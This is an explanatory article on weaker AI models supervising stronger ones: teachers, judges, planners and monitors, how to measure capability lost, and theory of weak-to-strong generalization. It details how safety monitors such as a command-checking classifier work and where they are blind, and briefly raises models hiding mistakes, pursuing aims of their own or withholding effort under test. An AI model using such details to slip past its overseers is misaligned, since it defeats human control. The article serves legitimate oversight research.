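# Whether a weaker AI model can manage a stronger one without reducing its capabilities

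## What it means for a weaker model to manage a stronger one

AI developers now routinely put one language model in charge of another. The model in charge may write the examples the other model learns from, grade its answers, divide up its work or check its commands before they run. When the model in charge is the less capable of the two, as it often is, it is called a weak supervisor or weak manager, and the other is called the strong model. The capability gap is the difference between their results on the same tasks. The strong model's performance when working alone is the baseline for judging how much capability it keeps under a weak manager.

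One reason to use a weaker model as the manager is that it costs much less to run. A manager may have to read every step the strong model takes, or run many thousands of times during training. *SciOrch* (2026) describes a system in which a manager with only 8 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts) answers scientific questions by sending parts of them to other models. Larger managers would have made the training impractical, but a version with 4 billion parameters failed to produce valid plans.

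Another reason is trust, since engineers may have long experience with an older or simpler model and only weeks with the newest one. If they suspect the new model of hiding mistakes or pursuing aims of its own, a second copy is poorly suited to checking it, because the copy probably has the same fault. A weaker model may miss more, but its misses are less likely to coincide with the strong model's misbehaviour.

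Much of the research, though, started from a worry that people would become the weak supervisors. Developers steer models largely by having people rate their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably judge whether such code follows the user's wishes or is safe to run. To study this problem early, the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They admitted that the substitution is imperfect, because a future model will have learned a great deal about how humans behave and so may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors.

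Human supervisors also get bored. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, long asked its users by default to approve commands before it ran them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one request in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and an automated checker stopped 89 per cent of the same ones. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Still, a model only has to supervise better than the people it replaces, and these testers missed most of the dangerous commands.

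### Four roles

A supervisor can change the strong model's weights, change its inputs, or only choose which of its outputs take effect. The supervisor's role mostly determines which of these it does.

A teacher supplies the answers that the strong model trains on. A company might have a small model sort a hundred thousand customer emails into complaints and enquiries, then train a large model on the result. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a general model further on labelled examples. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of examples between thousands and millions. Fine-tuning changes the strong model's weights, so any harm from a bad teacher remains after the training ends. Researchers do use teachers that are worse than their students. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), small models, some with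 as few as one billion parameters, provide the training signal for two 8-billion-parameter students that outperform them even before training. The signal comes from the gap between a weak model and an even weaker one, so the teachers only need to show which direction is better.

A critic comments on the strong model's answer, and a judge scores it. In code review, a small model might write that a large one's program fails on an empty list, or give the program six out of ten. The effect depends on how developers use the comment or score. A comment normally goes back to the strong model as additional input. A score may help pick the best of several drafts, in which case it only affects which draft is selected. But developers can also use scores for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

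OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, in this way with a small judge model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI used one judge of 6 billion parameters for models of every size, up to 175 billion. The small judge needed less computing power than a larger one, made training more stable and gave equally strong results. However, the judge was trained on human ratings, so this is an example of a small model passing on human judgement, and weaker evidence that a small model's own judgement would be good enough.

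A planner, or orchestrator, decides which model does each task. For example, a small model asked to prepare a product launch in Spain might send the market research to one large model and the advertising copy to another, then combine the results. The manager in *SciOrch* can choose from 16 commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the one in *ToolOrchestra* (2025) can call GPT-5 to write code or search queries, much as it calls a web search. A planner doesn't change the strong model's weights, but it controls the inputs, which gives it a good deal of power because the strong model may never see the original request.

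A monitor watches the stronger model and can intervene. Many programmers now work daily with the one in Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a classifier (a model that returns a verdict) examines each potentially harmful action before it runs. In that account, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, while the agent doing the programming could be a larger one. Other monitors read the strong model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it produces before it acts. The system in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) starts with small detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment and pass anything suspicious to monitors that use more compute.

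A monitor leaves the stronger model's weights unchanged and mainly controls which of the model's actions go through. In practice, this role overlaps a little with others. When the Claude Code classifier blocks an action, the agent's inputs also change, because it receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. If developers trained a model to avoid triggering its monitor, the monitor would also influence the weights and so act as a judge.

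### Small supervisors and constrained ones

A supervisor may be weak because it is a small model. The 4-billion-parameter planner that could not produce a valid plan had reached the limit of its ability, and more documents to read would probably not have helped. Developers can also weaken a supervisor on purpose by taking away its tools, its memory of earlier work or part of what it could read. The underlying model might then be as capable as the one it supervises.

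The Claude Code classifier works under this kind of constraint. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse cannot affect the verdict. It also removes the files and web pages the agent has read, since an attacker might have planted instructions in them. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Yet when Anthropic put the missing material back, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Giving the classifier only the commands let the fewest dangerous actions through, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

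So a constrained supervisor can do its job better than an unconstrained one, but it is hard to imagine a supervisor doing better because it is too small. Engineers can loosen a constraint by restoring access, whereas a model that is too small needs further training or a replacement. Results for small supervisors therefore do not automatically apply to constrained ones, and a supervisor such as Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code can be both small and constrained.

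### Three kinds of cost

Capability loss is any reduction in the strong model's performance caused by supervision. The model may give worse answers. It may need more computing, either to run the supervisor or to do the extra work needed to pass the supervisor's checks. Its work may also be delayed or stopped, even when it would have produced a good answer with little computing.

Suppose a strong model has to repair an online shop that sometimes charges customers twice. Working alone, it finds and fixes the fault in ten minutes. If a small model monitors it, the repair is the same and the computing bill rises by 3 per cent, but the monitor blocks the command that updates the payment database. The engineer who could approve the command has gone home, so the shop keeps charging some customers twice until morning. If the small model acts as a critic instead, the repair is correct and there is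 no overnight delay, but the strong model uses four times the computing because it has to answer five mistaken objections. If the small model plans the work, it wrongly blames the design of the checkout page and tells the strong model to rewrite the page, which takes nine minutes and leaves the bug in place.

A test of only the finished code would show no loss under the monitor or the critic, while the planner would rank first if the test measured only time and computing.

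Designers can often reduce one drawback of oversight by accepting more of another. The first stage of the Claude Code classifier is a quick yes or no, and on its own it would block 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flags and brings the figure down to 0.4 per cent, but it uses more computing and lets more of the dangerous actions through. Neither extra computing nor delay is trivial at scale. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors, and it expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a top-priority alarm within 30 minutes.

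The alignment researcher Jan Leike drew up a similar list in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which separates lost performance, development effort and the time a model takes to reach its users. He also suggested measuring lost quality as extra computing. If a model must always draft two answers and keep the better one to match its old standard, the tax is 100 per cent. This works where more drafts restore the quality. In the online shop they would not, because the planner has sent the strong model to the wrong page, and rewriting that page a second time would still leave customers paying twice.

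"Alignment tax" is the older name for performance given up to make a model behave as intended, though many writers also count money and time. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. An earlier form of the idea covered only time. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* proposed for debate that a careful project would need at least 50 per cent longer, or two years longer, than a rival that took every shortcut.

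Early measurements of the alignment tax were sometimes negative. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) compared models with and without a prompt that told them to be helpful, honest and harmless. In one set of tests, smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. The comparison used only a prompt, with no weak supervisor. A low alignment tax shows that a model can behave well with little loss of capability, but it doesn't show that this holds when a weaker model manages a stronger one.

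### A cap or a pointer

There are two opposite intuitions about how much capability a stronger model should lose when a weaker one manages it. One is that the supervisor's ability limits the stronger model's performance. A model trained on a weak teacher's labels should learn to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, because it is trained to match those labels. Bad plans can do similar damage. In the software-repair experiments of *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026), a weak manager gave an equally weak worker plausible but wrong plans, and the worker spent its effort carrying them out. With a strong manager, a weak worker solved 62 per cent of tasks, up from 51 per cent and about level with the 60 per cent that the strong model solved alone.

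The other intuition is that a supervisor only has to bring out abilities the stronger model already has, which is called elicitation, rather than teach it new ones. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted. A teacher would not have to explain this, and rough labels might be enough to elicit it.

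*Spine-Branch Coordination for Multi-agent Computer Use* (2026) tests a manager that splits up computer tasks among workers. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 as manager with the much weaker GPT-5.4-mini lowered scores by 0.07 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two of the three worker models, the team under the weak manager still did better than the worker alone, but with the strongest worker the advantage disappeared.

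The two intuitions probably do not apply equally to every role. Pointing can be enough only if the strong model sees the problem. A student in training sees it, and so does a model replying to a critic. A worker under a planner may receive only a fragment, and it cannot use its abilities on the parts it never receives. A monitor has no answers of its own to impose, so it cannot reduce the strong model's performance to its own level as a teacher might. Its weakness is more likely to show when it stops harmless work that it cannot recognize as harmless.

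## How to measure the capability lost to supervision

Burns and colleagues devised a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR) to tell how far a weak supervisor limits a stronger model and how far it guides the model toward using abilities it already has. Researchers have since adopted PGR in later training experiments.

Calculating PGR takes three training runs. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers and test it, which gives the weak score. The small model then labels a fresh set of examples, a large model trains on those labels, and its test result is the supervised score. Finally, another copy of the large model trains on correct answers, and its result is the strong ceiling. PGR is the share of the distance from the weak score to the ceiling that the supervised model covers:

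PGR = (supervised score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

A large model that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would have a PGR of 0. One that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1, and one that did worse than its supervisor would have a negative PGR.

### One PGR, two very different losses

PGR does not depend on how wide the gap is, so a trivial loss and a serious one can give the same PGR. The table therefore adds the retention ratio, which is the managed system's score divided by the strong model's unsupervised score. The table uses the ceiling in place of the unsupervised score.

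| Weak score | Strong ceiling | Supervised score | PGR | Points lost | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62 | 61.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 99% |
| 30 | 90 | 75 | 0.75 | 15 | 83% |

Few users would notice a half-point loss, but the 15-point loss would raise a failure rate of one task in ten to one in four.

PGR also becomes erratic when the gap is small, because the formula divides by the gap. If the ceiling is half a point above the weak score and the supervised model scores one point below its supervisor, PGR is −2. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the OpenAI experiment with small open models on 25 datasets and had to set four aside because the supervisor, the student and the ceiling all scored above 0.999 out of 1, leaving almost no gap to recover. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing models whose scores are far apart. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*,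 by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, did so and reached a PGR of 0.97. However, when the gap is wider, each hundredth by which PGR falls short of 1 represents more lost points.

The ceiling can also rise. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues trained the large model on ChatGPT conversations, without their ratings, before training it on weak labels. This raised both the supervised score and the score of the copy trained on correct labels. They therefore measured the ceiling again with the same extra training, and PGR still improved by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. Using the old ceiling would have overstated the improvement.

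The retention ratio suits planners, critics and monitors because calculating it doesn't require training the strong model. However, it can understate losses. If a score falls from 99 to 98, the ratio is 99 per cent even though the number of errors has doubled. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing scores 50 on average, a fall from 90 to 75 removes three eighths of the model's advantage over guessing, but the ratio is still 83 per cent.

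Publishing the raw scores and the points lost is safer. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) does this for judge models trained on weak labels. On familiar kinds of data, its best method finished 0.11 points above the ceiling on average. On unfamiliar data, it finished 5.45 points below a model trained on correct labels for that data. Only 0.23 of those points were lost to the weak labels. The other 5.22 came from the change of domain, since a model trained on correct labels from the original domain lost them too.

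### Four arms

A fair test compares four setups on the same tasks: the strong model alone, the strong model alone with as much compute as the whole managed system uses, the weak model alone, and the managed system.

Almost any arrangement looks good if the experiment doesn't also test the strong model by itself. A managed system that scores 80 improves on a weak model that scores 60, but the strong model might have scored 95 without supervision. This comparison is easy to forget in training experiments, where researchers focus on the ceiling. Burns and colleagues found that, at the largest model sizes, prompting the strong model with a few correct examples became competitive with training it on weak labels.

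The arm with matched computing is needed because a managed system usually uses more computing than the strong model does alone. Suppose the strong model scores 70 alone, 73 under a manager, and 78 when it uses the same computing as the managed system to draft several answers and submit the most common one. The managed system is then 5 points below what the strong model can do with equal computing, even though it beats the strong model's original score.

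Researchers have documented this problem in studies of model teams, though those studies mostly test whether several agents beat one rather than whether a weak manager holds back a strong worker. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine of them. A team beat a single model that answered once in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the single model could draw several answers. In one of the nine studies, a single attempt scored 67.0 per cent on average, a debate among five agents scored 71.5, and a simple vote among five separate answers, without debate, scored 74.7. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared teams and single models with equal reasoning budgets. The single model was the best system, or statistically level with the best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too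 short for useful reasoning.

Matching computing is hard because it can be measured in several ways. *PACE* lists six measures: reasoning text, total text read and written, money, waiting time, the number of separate attempts, and calls to outside tools. Few experiments can equalise them all. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but teams with a central orchestrator still had a coordination overhead of 285 per cent. Systems with the same budget may also use different amounts of it. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini 2.5 model's visible reasoning levelled off well below its budget, whereas a team with the same budget produced more.

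Sajjadi Mohammadabadi solves this by matching resources in one direction. A team's gain counts only if the single model it beat had at least as much of the chosen resources, and a comparison with a single model can rule out a gain only if that model had no more than the team. For supervision, this means that showing no loss requires a baseline with at least as much compute as the managed system, while showing a loss requires a baseline with no more.

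A developer needs both strong-model arms. Comparison with the strong model working as usual shows whether users will get worse results than before, while the matched arm shows what the strong model could have done with the supervisor's computing. A developer who reports the loss against the matched arm should not also count the extra computing separately, because that comparison already includes it.

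Testing the weak model alone is necessary to tell whether the strong model contributes anything. If the strong model scores 90 and the managed system scores 72, the retention ratio is 80 per cent. But if the weak model also scores 72 alone, the company is paying for the strong model without getting a higher score.

People who estimate a managed system's performance from the supervisor's error rate leave out how the agent responds to those errors. The Claude Code classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. If its errors were independent, about a third of tasks with 100 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked at least once. Anywhere from none to all of those tasks could fail, depending on how well the agent finds another route, so measuring the loss requires running the whole system.

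### Which tasks to include

Suppose a test has 1,000 tasks and the weak model can do 800 of them. The strong model solves all 800 with or without a manager. Of the other 200, it solves 100 alone and 50 when managed. Its total falls from 900 to 850, a retention ratio of 94 per cent, but it loses half of its successes on the tasks the weak model can't do, which are the only ones that need the strong model.

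Evaluators should therefore split results by difficulty. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found specialist models whose average scores across five difficulty levels were almost identical, even though the gap between the best model and the rest widened sharply on harder tasks. Supervision may also reduce performance on easier tasks. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of the tasks, probably because there was less room for improvement and the overhead of coordination remained.

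The way researchers split the tasks can create a false loss. If they select the tasks that the strong model solved in its baseline run, its baseline score on them is 100 per cent by construction. Any second run will score lower, with or without a manager, because some of those successes were lucky. Sorting tasks by the weak model's results in separate runs avoids this.

A test should also cover abilities that the supervision did not target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to correct ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small models. The small models had no weak supervisor, but any training that changes a model's weights carries the same risk of side effects. The researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and the ability to follow precise instructions. General knowledge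 held steady or improved in eight of the ten final models, but instruction-following fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

### Why "no significant difference" is weak evidence

All ten of those models passed the capability check. A model failed only if the 95 per cent confidence interval around its score (the range of true scores reasonably compatible with the result) lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, these intervals are so wide that a model could drop by up to about 11 to 13 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the check as a way to rule out a collapse. All ten scores fell, which is also hard to attribute to chance. If the runs were independent and the training had no effect, the probability would be about one in a thousand, though some runs shared a starting model, which makes a coincidence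 somewhat more likely.

A conventional significance test assumes that two systems are equal and measures the evidence against that assumption. A test with few tasks rarely produces enough evidence to reject it, so running very few tasks is the easiest way to show "no significant difference". In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model, a cheaper version of an existing one, performed as well as the original. None came with a threshold, set beforehand, for how large a difference would count as negligible.

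A non-inferiority test reverses the usual burden of proof by assuming that the managed system is worse by at least some margin until there is evidence against this. The tester picks the margin before seeing any results, runs both systems and calculates a confidence interval for the difference in their scores. The managed system passes if the interval excludes any loss as large as the margin. For example, if it scores 0.3 points lower, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 0.8 points higher, it passes with a margin of two points and fails with a margin of one. Failing does not prove that the supervisor does harm, since the test may have been too small. A system can also pass while being measurably worse, if the loss is smaller than the margin.

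The choice of margin is open to abuse because almost anything can pass with a generous one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement with customers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin its data support. In the example above, that margin would be 1.4 points.

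### How many tasks a test needs

Singh's formulas give the size of test required. When the two arms use different tasks, each needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / m²

where p is the accuracy and m the margin, both as fractions. The figure 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5 per cent level, which means that a system whose true loss equals the margin will slip through one time in twenty. The figure 0.842 corresponds to 80 per cent power, so a system with no loss at all will pass four times in five. At 60 per cent accuracy, ruling out a five-point loss takes about 1,190 tasks per arm. Ruling out a one-point loss takes about 29,700, because a margin one fifth as wide needs 25 times as many tasks.

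Running the same tasks in both arms greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. Tasks that both systems solve or both fail cancel out, so only tasks with different outcomes add noise. The share of these tasks replaces the term 2p(1 − p). If that share is 10 per cent, about 6,200 tasks are enough for a one-point margin and about 250 for a five-point margin.

The managed and unmanaged agents may differ on more than 10 per cent of tasks. Singh found a median of 12 per cent across 1,707 comparisons of compressed models with their originals. A managed agent could well differ more from an unmanaged one, since a language model often fails a task it solved an hour earlier. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) uses an example in which the chance of success is spread evenly across tasks from 0 to 100 per cent. There, two runs of the same model would differ on a third of the tasks, and a one-point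 margin would need about 20,600 tasks.

These numbers also assume that the supervisor does no harm. If it actually lowers the score by half a point and the margin is one point, the difference the test must detect is halved, so it needs four times as many tasks. It needs still more if the tasks are related. Miller found that when many questions shared a reading passage, the uncertainty in a model's score was up to three times as large as a naive calculation gave. Coding tasks drawn from the same few projects could have the same problem. When new tasks are hard to write, repeating each existing task helps. In Miller's example, two attempts per question instead of one cut the variance of a score by a third.

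Most experiments on managed agents are far smaller than this. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per configuration on two of their six benchmarks. If accuracy is 60 per cent and each arm uses separate tasks, a test of that size can reliably rule out only losses of about 39 points or more. Their other benchmarks used 50 to 100 tasks, which is enough to detect the halving of scores they saw on some planning tasks but far too few to show that a loss is minimal.

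Detecting a loss can take fewer tasks than ruling one out. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) considers only the tasks that exactly one of two models solves, and tests whether one model fails more than half of them. Suppose that out of 1,000 tasks, the strong model solves 60 only when alone and 40 only when managed. A 60–40 split or worse would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, so this is fair evidence of a two-point loss.

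Even when the measured loss is zero, the model may be solving different tasks. In 145 of Singh's comparisons, the compressed model had the same score as the original, but in 128 of those it got different questions right. Similarly, a manager could make the stronger model fail 50 tasks it solves alone and solve 50 others it fails alone. The retention ratio would be perfect, but a customer who relied on one of the lost tasks would be worse off.

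### Plotting the benefit against the cost

A measurement of the capability lost to supervision means little without a measurement of the harm prevented. A monitor can achieve a retention ratio of 100 per cent by approving every action, or prevent all harm by blocking every action. Both measurements must come from the same runs. Otherwise, a developer could measure the capability lost with the monitor on a lenient setting and the harm prevented with it on a strict one.

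Testers measure the trade-off by mixing ordinary tasks with tasks that contain a planted dangerous action and running the full set at several levels of strictness. With the monitor off, the agent might finish 70 per cent of the ordinary tasks and carry out every dangerous action. With a lenient monitor, it might finish 69 per cent while the monitor stops 60 per cent of the dangerous actions. With a strict monitor, those figures might be 65 and 90 per cent. If an even stricter setting gives 60 and 88 per cent, there is no reason to use it, because the strict setting is better on both measures. The remaining settings form the trade-off curve. One supervisor is better than another if it stops more dangerous actions at the same rate of task completion. Computing and delay need separate curves, including one for monitoring overhead, which is the computing used for monitoring as a share of the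 computing being monitored.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues scored safety and capability on the same trained models but treated capability as a pass-or-fail test. A method that failed was disqualified, however much safer it made the model, and a method that passed got no extra credit for passing by a wide margin. This makes it easy to choose a winner automatically, but it hides the tradeoff between safety and capability. A developer willing to lose two points in mathematics for much less deception could not find the right method from the rankings.

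*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) compares 24 compressed coding models by the share of tasks they solve and the energy they use per solved task. It keeps the trade-off curve, which consists of the models that no other model beats on both measures. Because energy readings for the same model varied by up to a fifth between sessions, it highlights an energy difference only if a model's lead is at least 40 per cent or a repeat measurement supports it. Trade-off curves for supervisors need similar caution, because two settings half a point apart on a few hundred tasks may well rank in the opposite order in the next run.

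### When nobody has the correct answers

All these measurements of quality require someone to know which answers are right. Burns and colleagues point out that correct labels would not exist for the superhuman models that their experiment imitates. Without them, nobody could train the copy that sets the ceiling, so nobody could calculate PGR. After seeing results vary widely between datasets, EleutherAI similarly concluded that even if a model happens to learn the right thing from weak labels, confirming it takes a more reliable source of truth than ordinary human supervision.

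Developers can still measure the computing and the delays, and they can count how often the managed and unmanaged systems disagree. For short answers, the loss in accuracy cannot exceed the rate of disagreement, because identical answers are either both right or both wrong. If the managed system answers 3 per cent of questions differently, it has lost at most three percentage points. This limit is useless for long programs or reports, because two versions are almost never identical and may be equally good.

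The alternative is to measure the loss on problems with known answers and assume that it is similar on problems without them. Burns and colleagues warn that their own results may be too favourable. The models' original training data probably included questions similar to the test questions, and abilities that people demonstrate there may be easier to bring out than ones a model develops by itself. If a strong model withholds effort when tested alone, the ceiling is too low and the measured loss is smaller than the real one.

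## What theory says about the limit a weak supervisor sets

When nobody knows the correct answers, a developer cannot measure how much a weak teacher holds back a stronger student, and needs another reason to expect the loss to be small. The main one is the elicitation argument, that weak labels only have to bring out an ability the student already has. The student would have gained that ability in pretraining, the initial training on a large amount of text before fine-tuning.

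Suppose a pretrained model can tell whether a film review is favourable and whether it is long. A weak teacher labels 1,000 reviews as favourable or unfavourable and gets 800 right. The model's own judgement of favourability matches about 800 of these labels, while length matches about 500, no better than chance. Training selects the feature that best matches the labels, so the model learns to use favourability and then classifies nearly every review correctly despite the 200 wrong labels.

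A strong model may also be able to predict the teacher's verdicts, including the wrong ones. Those predictions would match all 1,000 labels, which is a closer match than the correct answers would give, but a student that learned to make them would be right only 80 per cent of the time, like its teacher. Much of the theory is about what might keep the student from learning to do this.

### The misfit bound

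*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) made part of the argument precise. It describes a pretrained model as a representation, a list of numbers the model computes from each input, and fine-tuning as learning a simple formula over those numbers. The strong model has the better representation, which gives it a head start on a new task, much as knowing Spanish and French helps someone learn Italian.

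Their result relates three quantities, all of them average squared differences. The teacher's error is the difference between the teacher's answers and the correct ones, and the student's error has the same definition. The misfit is the difference between the teacher's answers and the student's after training. Under the paper's assumptions,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

With a teacher error of 0.20 and a misfit of 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

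The proof is geometric. Each set of answers is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The student can reach only some of these points, and training takes it to the reachable point nearest the teacher's point. Charikar and colleagues assume that the correct answers are also a reachable point and that the reachable points form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays within the set.

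The teacher, the student and the correct answers form a triangle. The angle at the student cannot be smaller than 90 degrees. If it were, the student could get closer to the teacher by moving a short way towards the correct answers, but it is already as close as it can get. At 90 degrees, by Pythagoras's theorem, the square of the side opposite the angle equals the sum of the other two squares, and a wider angle makes it larger. The teacher's error is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error.

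If the correct answers are within reach, a copy of the strong model trained on correct labels would have no error, so the student in the example is guaranteed to recover only a quarter of the gap. When fine-tuning adjusts only a weighted sum of the representation's numbers, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the student's error exactly 0.15, so three quarters of the teacher's error remains. The theorem proves that a student can beat its teacher, which is a much weaker claim than minimal loss.

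Misfit is practical because a developer can measure it without knowing any correct answers. In simulations and on real data, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's improvement closely tracked misfit. But this depends on the student being able to represent the task. A looser version of the theorem allows the student to fall slightly short and adds a term that grows with the square root of the shortfall. A shortfall of 0.01 has a square root of 0.1, so unless the unspecified constant multiplying it is small, the added term could cancel the gain of 0.05.

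Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example in which misfit gives no indication of whether the student improved. The same teacher trains the same student in two hypothetical worlds that differ only in their correct answers, and the misfit is 1 in both. The student's error is higher than the teacher's in one world (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25). The student cannot represent part of the correct answer, so some of its disagreement with the teacher reflects its own limitations. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two worlds. In the simplest of Li and Cai's simulations, about 100 correct labels were enough to judge whether the student had improved on the teacher, with the right result nine times in ten.

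### Correcting wrong labels and filling in missing ones

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) offers a different account of what prevents imitation. Its main example uses a very weak teacher, which labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only counts words can copy this rule perfectly by giving weight only to those two words. It then repeats all the rule's mistakes and has to guess when a review contains neither word.

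A student with a richer representation may correct some of the teacher's wrong labels and also handle reviews that the teacher left unlabelled. The proof relies on neighbours, which in this example are paraphrases of the same review. It assumes that wrongly labelled reviews have many correctly labelled neighbours, a property called expansion, and that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. To reproduce a wrong label, such a student must also get many of the neighbours wrong. The teacher labelled those correctly, so copying the mistake makes the student fit the labels worse overall.

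To test this, Lang and colleagues trained a simple classifier, the student, on top of an existing language model's representations of IMDb film reviews. Among the negative reviews that the rule covered, the rule mislabelled 11 per cent, while the student got 4 per cent wrong in the worst of five training runs. Among the positive reviews it covered, the rule mislabelled 33 per cent and the student's worst run got 35 per cent wrong. Measured expansion was 0.85 for the negative reviews but 0.50 for the positive ones, so the theory did not guarantee improvement on the positive ones. On reviews the rule did not label, the student got 16 per cent of the negative ones and 29 per cent of the positive ones wrong, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

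### Why students learn consistent mistakes

Lang and colleagues point out that a model's labeling need not be random, though theorists often treat wrong labels as random noise. A fixed teacher gives the same input the same label every time, so its mistakes may form a pattern that the student can learn.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 favourable reviews and wrongly marks 200 of them as unfavourable. If those 200 are random, the student cannot predict them without memorising them, and the simplest way to fit most of the labels is to call every review favourable, which gets all 1,000 right. If the 200 are instead the reviews that mention subtitles, a student that notices this fits the labels best by getting all 200 wrong, while a student too limited to notice would still get them right. Extra ability can therefore make a student worse, which is one reason to share Burns and colleagues' worry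 about future models copying human errors.

Li and Cai show which errors pass from teacher to student when the student learns in a linear way. In the basic case, the student inherits in full any error it can represent and filters out the rest. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the teachers have the same average error of 5. The student's error is 3 in the case where the teacher's largest errors are ones the student can't represent, and 6 in the other. A developer who picks the most accurate teacher may therefore not get the most accurate student, though Li and Cai tested this only on synthetic data.

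Some of a teacher's errors do behave like random noise. A teacher that learned from a small, noisy sample will have picked up quirks of that sample, and statisticians call the resulting error variance. Dong, in *Understanding Post-training through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, calculates how much of it a student inherits when both models could in principle represent the task. Let the teacher use *w* features (independent directions in its representation) and the student *s*, let *o* measure the overlap between them, and let the teacher label *N* examples. Then

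student's variance / teacher's variance = [*o* + (*s* / *N*)(*w* − *o*)] / *w*

With 100 teacher features, 20 student features, an overlap of 10 and 2,000 weak labels, the ratio is 0.109, so almost nine tenths of this error disappears. More labels would lower the ratio towards 0.10 but no further, because the student keeps all the teacher's quirks within the overlap. A teacher that represents the world differently from its student is therefore more useful than an equally accurate one that resembles it. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) gives a similarly optimistic result for this kind of error. When variance dominates a teacher's error, a suitable student's error can always fall faster with more data than the teacher's does.

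Bias is harder to remove. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study teachers that rely on misleading cues. A teacher might recognise cows by the pasture behind them, because few of its training pictures showed a cow anywhere else. If unusual pictures, such as cows in a desert, are equally common in the teacher's and the student's training data, the student outperforms its teacher given enough of the teacher's labels. If the proportions differ, the student may fail to improve even with unlimited labels.

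Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four sets of real images. When the teacher had learned from skewed pictures, giving the student a more balanced collection reduced the student's gain, presumably because the teacher mislabelled many of the added pictures in the same way. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about was a partial remedy, improving average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons.

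### When training goes on too long

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed small neural networks and found that, with plentiful data, the student corrected its teacher's labels early in training but could then get worse.

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general limit for a family of loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. The gap between the student's error and the teacher's cannot exceed a constant times the square root of their disagreement. If the student has unlimited weak labels and fits them perfectly, the disagreement vanishes and the student performs at the teacher's level. The misfit bound also guarantees no gain when misfit is zero. But under the assumptions of Charikar and colleagues, any disagreement means the student is better than the teacher, whereas this limit also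 allows it to be worse.

The usual remedy is early stopping, which means ending training before the student fits the weak labels too closely. Choosing when to stop is difficult without some correct answers to test the student on.

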